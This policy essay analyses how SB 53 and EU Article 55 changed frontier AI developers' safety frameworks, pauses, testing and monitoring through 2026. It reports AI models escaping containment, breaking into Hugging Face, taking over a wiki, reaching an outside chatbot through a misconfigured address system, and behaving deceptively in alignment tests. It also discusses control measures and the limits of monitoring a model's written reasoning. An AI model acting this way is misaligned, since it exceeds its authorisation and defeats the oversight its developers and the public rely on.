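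Disclosure to customers works less well for AI than for restaurants, because diners who avoid a dirty kitchen protect their own health, while an AI developer's customers bear little of the risk. Investors have a stronger reason to care, but they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. Employers bear more of the cost of ordinary workplace accidents, and Levine (2012) told Congress that safety inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

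The greenhouse gas study shows that disclosure can help even when the harm falls on outsiders. But power plants report their emissions, which anyone can compare across plants and years. Safety frameworks can't be compared this way because each developer defines its own thresholds. This may be a bigger obstacle for AI disclosure than the fact that the victims are outsiders. Requiring every developer to run the same test on its models would help, even if the test measured only one part of the danger.

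The findings about evasion apply to AI better than the findings about success. Surgeons chose easier patients because they knew things about them that the published rates could not capture, and AI developers likewise know more about their models than published measures show. Thresholds can also lead to evasion. The National Academies cite a study in which some small firms stored hazardous chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay below the limit for a planning rule. A developer could similarly keep a training run just under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

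Inspection should work for AI where inspectors can recognise a fault. They can check who has access to a model's weights, whether the company encrypts them, and whether a test environment has no connection to the internet. For these tasks, the evidence from California's workplaces is encouraging. It offers much less support for inspecting whether a model would deceive its developer or help a terrorist, because experts do not yet agree on what a safe result looks like. To assess those risks, a regulator would need to work more like Britain's offshore officials, with enough specialists to challenge a company's reasoning. There are only a few frontier developers, so a government could afford to send such a team to each one.

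## What AI developers changed after the duties took effect

Researchers had years of data on restaurants, mines and factories, but the AI duties are newer. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission could not fine developers until August 2026. Since the duties began, the largest developers have rewritten their safety frameworks, weakened some of their best-known promises, halted training and held back a model, but it is harder to tell which of these changes the law caused.

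### Telling a legal effect from a coincidence

A change is more likely to be a result of the duty if it came after the duty took effect, the developer credited the law, developers not subject to the duty didn't make the same change, and nothing else explains it.

Each of these tests can mislead. A developer may start complying long before a duty applies, so a comparison that begins in August 2025 can miss part of the AI Act's effect. A developer under investigation has a reason not to credit the law with a new safeguard, because doing so would suggest that it was in breach before. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all frontier developers do business in both California and the EU. The closest to an unaffected group is a few Chinese companies, which differ from American ones in many other ways.

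The content of a change is sometimes better evidence of why it was made than its date. If a developer adds something that only one law requires, that law is the most likely explanation.

Companies' own practices have also shaped the laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of Anthropic's safety policy by the research group GovAI, describes developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. CSIS similarly found that the state laws that passed mirror industry practice. When lawmakers write existing practice into law, developers can comply fully without changing anything, so compliance alone isn't evidence that a law had an effect.

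In February 2026 it was too early to tell what developers had changed after the duties took effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated a safety framework during 2025. It described most risk management as voluntary and said only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements. Some developers were already doing voluntarily what a mitigation duty would require. According to the report, several companies chose to add safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

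### Safety frameworks before and after

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote their first frameworks before SB 53 required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies that developers had published by about August 2025 and listed conditions for halting development as a shared feature. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine policies, including those of all five companies. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many developers had promised to write such a policy, and Meta cited that promise in its own.

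The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best source on what happened next. It had a panel of outside experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found that the same five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

| Developer | Before the duties | Added since | Weakened or missing by mid-2026 |
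|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds; no release of a "High" capability model until OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk | A separate framework for legal compliance, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Weaker pause pledge; company leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds; a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | A separate framework for SB 53; a safety roadmap; risk reports with outside review | No promise to pause alone; few numerical thresholds |
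| Google DeepMind | Capability thresholds and a pause commitment | Sections on manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Pause commitment effectively void; no clear body that can halt a release |
| Meta | Capability thresholds | More detail on how harm could occur; provisions on loss of control | Weaker pause pledge; undisclosed thresholds; no board power over releases |
| xAI | Thresholds that relied heavily on benchmark scores | An updated framework with some analysis of how harm could occur | No decision-making or oversight body; no procedure that links a crossed threshold to a release decision |

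xAI shows why a number in a framework may not achieve much. METR had singled out its policy for its use of quantitative benchmarks, which most other developers avoided. But the institute's reviewers found that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding", because nobody at the company had a defined duty to act when a model crossed one.

The clearest legal effect is that some companies now write a document specifically for regulators. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, though it said that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. By that account, SB 53 led Anthropic to write the document but explains much less of what the company does.

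The list of dangers in each framework is a better test of whether the law changed the content. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits it. OpenAI and Google, which signed the Code, now cover manipulation. Anthropic's description of its SB 53 framework mentions cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Meta refused to sign the Code, and the institute's reviewers noted that it had not tested for manipulation.

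One would expect this if the Code were the reason. Public pressure would have affected Meta at least as much as OpenAI, and a developer concerned only with SB 53 would not have needed to add manipulation. But the comparison covers only four companies, and Google may have had other reasons. Anthropic also signed the Code, so it presumably covers manipulation in the confidential framework it sends to the AI Office.

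OpenAI has publicly added manipulation to its list of dangers, but without the three risk tiers or the estimates of probability and severity that it gives for each of the others. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release is a better way to catch influence campaigns than testing before release. This is reasonable, since such campaigns depend on many accounts working together, but the Code still requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, including manipulation. OpenAI's confidential framework may contain the missing tiers.

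### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards that had to be in place before the company's models reached each one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

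On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. The policy now includes industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The institute's reviewers said Anthropic had moved from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one, depending on competitors.

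Anthropic cited competition as its reason for easing its safety restrictions. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to binding itself in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

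This argument has some merit, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the public may end up less safe. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and a developer at the frontier will nearly always have a competitor close behind. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges.

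SB 53 did not prevent the retreat, and probably could not have. A developer may change even its legally required framework if it publishes a justification, and Anthropic keeps its scaling policy, which it calls "voluntary" (Anthropic, 2026), separate from that framework. Anthropic revised the policy three times in the 20 months after first publishing it, and four more times between the release of version 3.0 and 8 July.

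The EU Code constrains Anthropic more firmly, because the company's commitment under it to hold back a model with unacceptable risk is still in effect. But if Anthropic came to believe that falling behind was the greater danger, it could try to change its acceptance criteria to reflect that belief. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to object.

### Whether SB 53 made promises vaguer

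SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because California can punish them for breaking their own frameworks. The details suggest mostly other causes for the weaker pause pledges, though the pledges look like what critics predicted.

OpenAI made its requirements depend on its competitors' conduct before either duty applied. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, it reserved the option to adjust them if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk did not rise (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Vague thresholds also predate the duties. The Future of Life Institute has criticised the lack of numbers since earlier editions of its index.

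OpenAI has barely changed its most important requirement, which covers what it must do about an unacceptable risk before release. Its framework for the new laws requires measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, almost the same words as in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

The newer document is more specific about procedure. OpenAI promises to leave a safety margin and to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Both commitments closely follow the EU Code. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when its tests could not rule this out. The final decision still rests on what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

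SB 53 may have changed which documents companies put their commitments in more than how they word them. OpenAI designed its legal framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The legal framework covers released models, and internal models only in some cases.

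If OpenAI trained a Critical model without the promised safeguards, the Attorney General would have to argue that the Preparedness Framework is also part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. That argument is plausible, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and the act defines a framework by its content. OpenAI would reply that it had clearly named a different document as its SB 53 framework. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure without making its promises vaguer, by publishing the most demanding ones in a separate document. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic separated their documents for this reason, and differences in how laws define terms could explain the separation.

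### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has reported stopping its own work at least four times in 2026. These stoppages are the most expensive safety measures any developer has described since the duties began, and OpenAI gave a specific trigger for each.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed on 20 July that the company had let some staff use a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. KQED reported that in one incident the model escaped an environment with no path to the open internet and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

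The next stoppage came right after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work in which the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting that work resume.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

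OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, and they are enough to explain it. Its models had just broken into another company, and the next one was likely to be better at hacking. OpenAI mentioned no law, though the timing is compatible with a legal explanation. It announced the pause 16 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers and eight days after California lawmakers held a hearing on the breach. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before either duty applied, already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. SB 53 may have given OpenAI an extra reason to keep this earlier promise.

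These changes affected how models were trained and tested, as well as paperwork. OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its most capable models. It estimated that this added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Under the new rules, staff who receive an urgent alert must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research showing that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that danger.

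On 20 September, soon after the new rules took effect, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in training found a badly configured part of the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

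OpenAI's response was far better than its response to the warnings before the Hugging Face breach, but the company still seems to have missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

### The shelved model and the new reviews

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

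The EU Code is meant to produce decisions like this one, but this decision is weak evidence that the Code had an effect. OpenAI attributed it to the company's own standards. After a series of public breaches, OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell a model that went beyond its instructions, because businesses that give an AI agent access to their computers care directly about that kind of failure.

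Stronger evidence that Article 55 had an effect would be a developer delaying a model only in Europe and naming the AI Act as the reason. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence because they affected training, which serves every market at once. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls, rather than either of the two AI laws, to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. This was the firmest government intervention in a release during 2026.

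On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those of Britain's offshore oil operators. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

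In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the three stages the company now takes a model through, from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages and OpenAI's own code | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring |
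| Public release | Customers' systems | The same tests and filters, plus investigations of misuse afterwards |

OpenAI puts containment first because of what went wrong in the summer, and it concedes that it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm during research. According to 日本時事新聞, the company uses its strongest models to search for ways out of containment, and the system stops work automatically if a model reaches the internet. A central control system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the work.

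OpenAI linked the stricter requirements to the Hugging Face breach. The changes support this account because many of them concern training and internal testing, where it is most doubtful that the AI Act applies and where SB 53 mainly requires descriptions and summaries. A company that wanted only to satisfy regulators would have concentrated on its released models.

Some developers outside both regimes have also shown similar restraint. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers sometimes reduce a danger because they have seen it in their own tests, and in those cases the law may add little incentive.

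### Outside testing and security

When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, ten months after Article 55 took effect, outside testing was still weak. No company had run a human uplift trial, like the virus test in the earlier example, on the flagship model the institute examined. Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Some paid their outside testers, and others revealed little about whether testers could publish their findings.

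OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and worked with more outside groups. But it told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model that can escape or deceive its developer is dangerous from the time staff first use it, so testing completed later does not cover the risk from that earlier use.

These findings suggest that the Code's requirement for independent evaluators had not greatly changed industry practice before the Commission could enforce it. They do not prove that anyone broke the Code, which has exceptions and allows some payment.

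In November, OpenAI went further and announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover how assessors choose their topics, how to settle disputes, conflicts of interest and the right to publish. They address some of the problems with the limits OpenAI set on the summer's investigation.

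The law may have contributed more here than to the pauses. The AI Office had recently asked developers about outside evaluators, and California had just adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, two auditing laws that OpenAI had publicly supported. OpenAI could be preparing for audits it expects to become compulsory. Criticism of the summer's investigation is an equally good explanation, and all of these probably mattered.

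Much less is known about how well companies protect their model weights from theft. OpenAI's legal framework lists encryption, multi-person approval for access, and detailed logs, but does not identify which of these the company adopted because of the law. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies on protecting their weights, because they seldom disclose how well they do it. Article 55 could have led to large security improvements that nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can see. Because the results of the EU duty are mostly confidential, the public evidence is biased towards understating its effects.

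### What the scorecards measure

The institute's index is the most regular outside measure of developers' conduct. For the 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They worked from public documents and a company survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

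| Developer | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C or C+ | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
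| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI has two possible grades because the institute gives its score as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

If the laws had quickly improved safety, the companies most exposed to them should have gained on the Chinese developers. Of the five companies with published frameworks, Meta's grade rose, xAI's fell, and the other three stayed the same or slipped slightly. Of the three Chinese developers, two fell and one stayed the same. The companies with frameworks did slightly better, but the difference is too small to mean much. Between editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Either change could have moved a company by a third of a grade.

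xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code and then fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth to fourth. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a signature about how seriously a company takes safety, and even less about Article 55 itself, which applies whether or not a company signs. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a new framework that covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in more depth, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. This change could be a response to SB 53, to Article 55 or to the abilities of Meta's new model, Muse Spark.

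Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the whole Code but ranked last and had no published framework. The Code does not always require publication, so the low grade is not evidence of a breach. It does suggest that being based in the EU does not by itself make a developer careful.

The index has two further limits as a test of the law. Its evidence ends before the Hugging Face breach and before the Commission could impose fines, so it does not cover the period in which developers changed most. It also measures experts' opinions of quality rather than legal compliance. The institute gave its reviewers the relevant parts of SB 53 and the Code as background but told them to apply their own judgement, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still earn a D for a weak framework.

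Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models, provides an earlier baseline. The Future of Life Institute lists editions of the index from October 2023 and May 2024, before either duty applied. These can help researchers distinguish changes caused by the law from trends already under way.

Official information on compliance is scarcer still. In August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee, said compliance with the law was unclear, though she was not accusing the companies of breaking it. According to Mission Local, she also said it was "no secret" that when lawmakers passed the act, no frontier company had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. An incident-reporting system that is expected to produce few reports will give lawmakers little information about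 compliance.

### How far each change can be credited to the law

In the table, "strong" means the developer names the law and no other explanation fits equally well. "Moderate" means the content of the change points to a particular law. "Weak" means there is little evidence for a legal explanation beyond the timing or a general resemblance to what the law requires.

| Change | Likely main cause | Attribution to a legal duty |
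|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic write separate compliance frameworks | SB 53, and for OpenAI also the EU Code | Strong. Both companies say so |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind add manipulation to their frameworks | The EU Code | Moderate. The Code requires it and SB 53 does not |
| OpenAI promises safety margins and written justifications | The EU Code | Moderate. The wording closely follows the Code |
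| Meta adds loss of control | SB 53, Article 55 or a more capable model | Weak to moderate. Both laws cover this danger, but so do Meta's competitors |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, and three others weaken theirs | Competition | Weak. Anthropic cites competitors, and OpenAI's clause on competitors predates SB 53 |
| OpenAI pauses access to a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed | Weak. OpenAI names the failures as the reason |
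| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning in the summer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Weak. The EU's powers had just begun, but OpenAI names no law |
| OpenAI pauses training from 20 September to 1 October | An agent's access to the internet | Weak. The pause directly followed the incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Weak. The decision fits the Code, but OpenAI cites its own standards |
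| OpenAI introduces staged reviews and works towards safety cases | The summer's breaches | Weak. Many of the changes concern training, where the laws ask least |
| OpenAI admits embedded outside assessors | Criticism of the summer's investigation and expected audits | Weak to moderate. The AI Office had just asked about outside evaluators |
| Developers improve security against theft of their models | Unknown | Impossible to judge from public evidence |

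## Whether disclosure should come before fixed safety standards

Outsiders can trace few of the changes at AI companies to either law, so lawmakers considering a stricter law have little evidence to work from. Some see this as a reason to collect evidence before setting fixed safety standards. Others want standards now, because the companies control most of the evidence. California's legislature passed a bill with safety standards in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and then passed a disclosure law in 2025. Lawmakers proposed standards again in December 2026.

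### The case for collecting evidence first

After the 2024 veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. SB 53 was an attempt to turn its recommendations into law. The Carnegie guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and others calls the approach "trust but verify". Because developers have much of the technical expertise, they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check their claims.

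The guide describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing information for the next law. John Bailey, writing for AEI, also argues for gathering evidence before setting standards.

The virus test described earlier shows the problem with writing a standard too soon. Suppose that in 2025 lawmakers had barred any model that enabled untrained people to complete half the steps towards making a dangerous virus. The 50 percent threshold would have been a guess. If it was too low, the law would have kept useful models off the market for no benefit. If it was too high, a developer whose model scored 45 percent could have cited the law as proof that the model was safe. A mistaken threshold is also hard to remove once companies have built their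 testing around it.

Tino Cuéllar, who helped develop this approach, helped lead the California working group and co-wrote the Carnegie guide before he joined Anthropic, a company the approach regulates. His move is a reminder that an approach built on developers' expertise also suits developers, but it is no reason to reject the argument.

### The case for setting standards first

Under a disclosure law, the company that profits from a model still decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor of California in January, objects that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

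Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law to let agencies set binding standards, starting from the best practices in companies' own commitments, which would save regulators from inventing their own. The group also praised the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed, which required reasonable safeguards and told developers not to release models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A word like "reasonable" avoids the need to guess a number, but a developer may not learn what it means until a court decides. The New York law that applies from January is closer to California's.

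Competition is another reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies know of basic practices that would reduce the danger but mostly don't follow them, because none will risk falling behind (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If he is right, more evidence would not change much, because the companies already know what would help. A rule that bound all of them would make a difference, because no company would fall behind the others by obeying it.

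Whether lawmakers should wait depends on how likely a catastrophe is in the meantime. Suppose a standard written today has an even chance of being well designed. A bad one wastes $2 billion and does no good, while a good one halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If lawmakers waited two years and learned which standard works, they would save an expected $1 billion but give up two years of possible protection. The saving and the loss are equal if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 500. If the chance is higher, lawmakers should act now.

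This assumes that disclosure delivers the evidence. If there is only an even chance that it will, waiting is worth half as much, and lawmakers should act if the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is above one in 1,000. But waiting is worth more if a bad standard would be hard to replace. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to settle the matter this way, but California has begun to test how quickly disclosure produces useful evidence.

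### Outdated rules and protected incumbents

Technical rules can go out of date before they take effect. Lawfare described SB 53's answer as a feedback loop, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year. Americans for Responsible Innovation still thought the law was too hard to update, and the department's recommendations don't change the law unless the legislature acts on them.

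The events of 2026 support the objection. SB 53's list of reportable incidents was out of date within seven months of taking effect, when it failed to cover the Hugging Face breach. The department's first recommendations were not due until 2027. Disclosure duties can therefore become outdated as easily as safety standards, and an agency's ability to revise the details without a new law matters more than the choice between them.

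Opponents of heavy duties also argue that such duties protect the largest companies. If a standard costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a challenger with $500 million spends 10 percent. Supporters of California's 2024 bill replied that it created no licensing regime and spared start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

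The reply is convincing for small companies, which stay far below the thresholds in these laws, but less so for a company that is about to cross a threshold and compete with Google, because its costs would jump just as it began to catch up. A disclosure law has the same flaw, though the jump is smaller.

### The bill Newsom vetoed and the one he signed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. The table compares SB 53 with the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024).

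| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety document | Write, follow and publish a safety protocol before training | Write, follow and publish a safety framework |
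| Level of safety | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None beyond the developer's own promises |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside checks | An independent audit every year from 2026 | Describe any use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
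| Oversight body | A Board of Frontier Models | No new body |
| Fines | A share of the cost of the computing power used for training, where a breach causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone comes to harm |

The main difference is in the third row. Under SB 1047, a developer that released the virus model with weak filters could have broken the law even if its safety protocol promised nothing better. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Mowshowitz explained that a court would have considered the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A weak protocol would have counted against the developer, whereas under SB 53 it mostly protects them. SB 1047 still did not require permission. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement later.

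The potential fines were also larger. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, so a developer that had spent $200 million on it could have paid up to $20 million, 20 times SB 53's maximum. But SB 53 is stricter in one way, because the state can fine a developer for breaking a promise even if nobody was harmed.

SB 1047's definition of an incident did not require an injury either. It included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That condition would have given OpenAI much the same argument after the Hugging Face breach as it has under SB 53. The bill's duties to prepare would have done more, since they required a developer to have security and a way to shut a model down before starting to train it.

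In his veto announcement, the Governor of California (2024) called for a "flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks and said SB 1047 fell short of one. In his veto message, he also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. This complaint applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mainly in how much it required of developers. OpenAI and other large technology companies had strongly opposed SB 1047.

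The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down weakened in stages. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final law does not list shutdown among the topics a framework must cover. Sixteen months after that draft, Newsom's administration recommended shutdown powers stronger than those he had vetoed.

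### What California proposed after the breaches

OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. On 21 August 2026, it proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

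OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This covers the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models downloaded private code, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki, where nothing was stolen. OpenAI also did not ask the state to set a level of safety, although its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development.

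Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives because asking for regulation let the company suggest that its unreleased models were impressively dangerous while taking credit for caution. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for rules had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. The request also came too late to have much chance in 2026, because the legislature's session had only days left.

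Newsom acted next. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to study four changes to the law by 16 November:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for regular audits
- having such organisations check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
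- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list that developers must report

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed. The bill had included provisions on independent audits and shutdown.

The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, went beyond those four questions. They called on the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which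 an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. The recommendations are not binding until lawmakers act on them.

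### AB 1 and evaluators inside the laboratory

Lawmakers introduced several AI bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. AB 1 is the closest to SB 53, and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan wrote it to strengthen that law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would lower the training threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Based on Epoch AI's May estimates, the lower threshold would cover about eighteen models instead of three.

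Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would include a well-funded start-up that does not sell anything yet.

Bauer-Kahan's bill would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. This would remove the incentive under SB 53 to skip assessments of internal use.

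The state would also place evaluators inside large developers. This could prevent a repeat of the summer's investigation, in which OpenAI set the dates and chose which questions were off limits. But finding enough evaluators may be hard. Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for verification organisations under SB 813, the auditing law he signed in September.

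AB 1 would add loss-of-control incidents like the summer's to the list of reportable events and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. If the bill had been law in May, and if it covers escapes that have not yet hurt anyone, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about its models' internet access about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Officials could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

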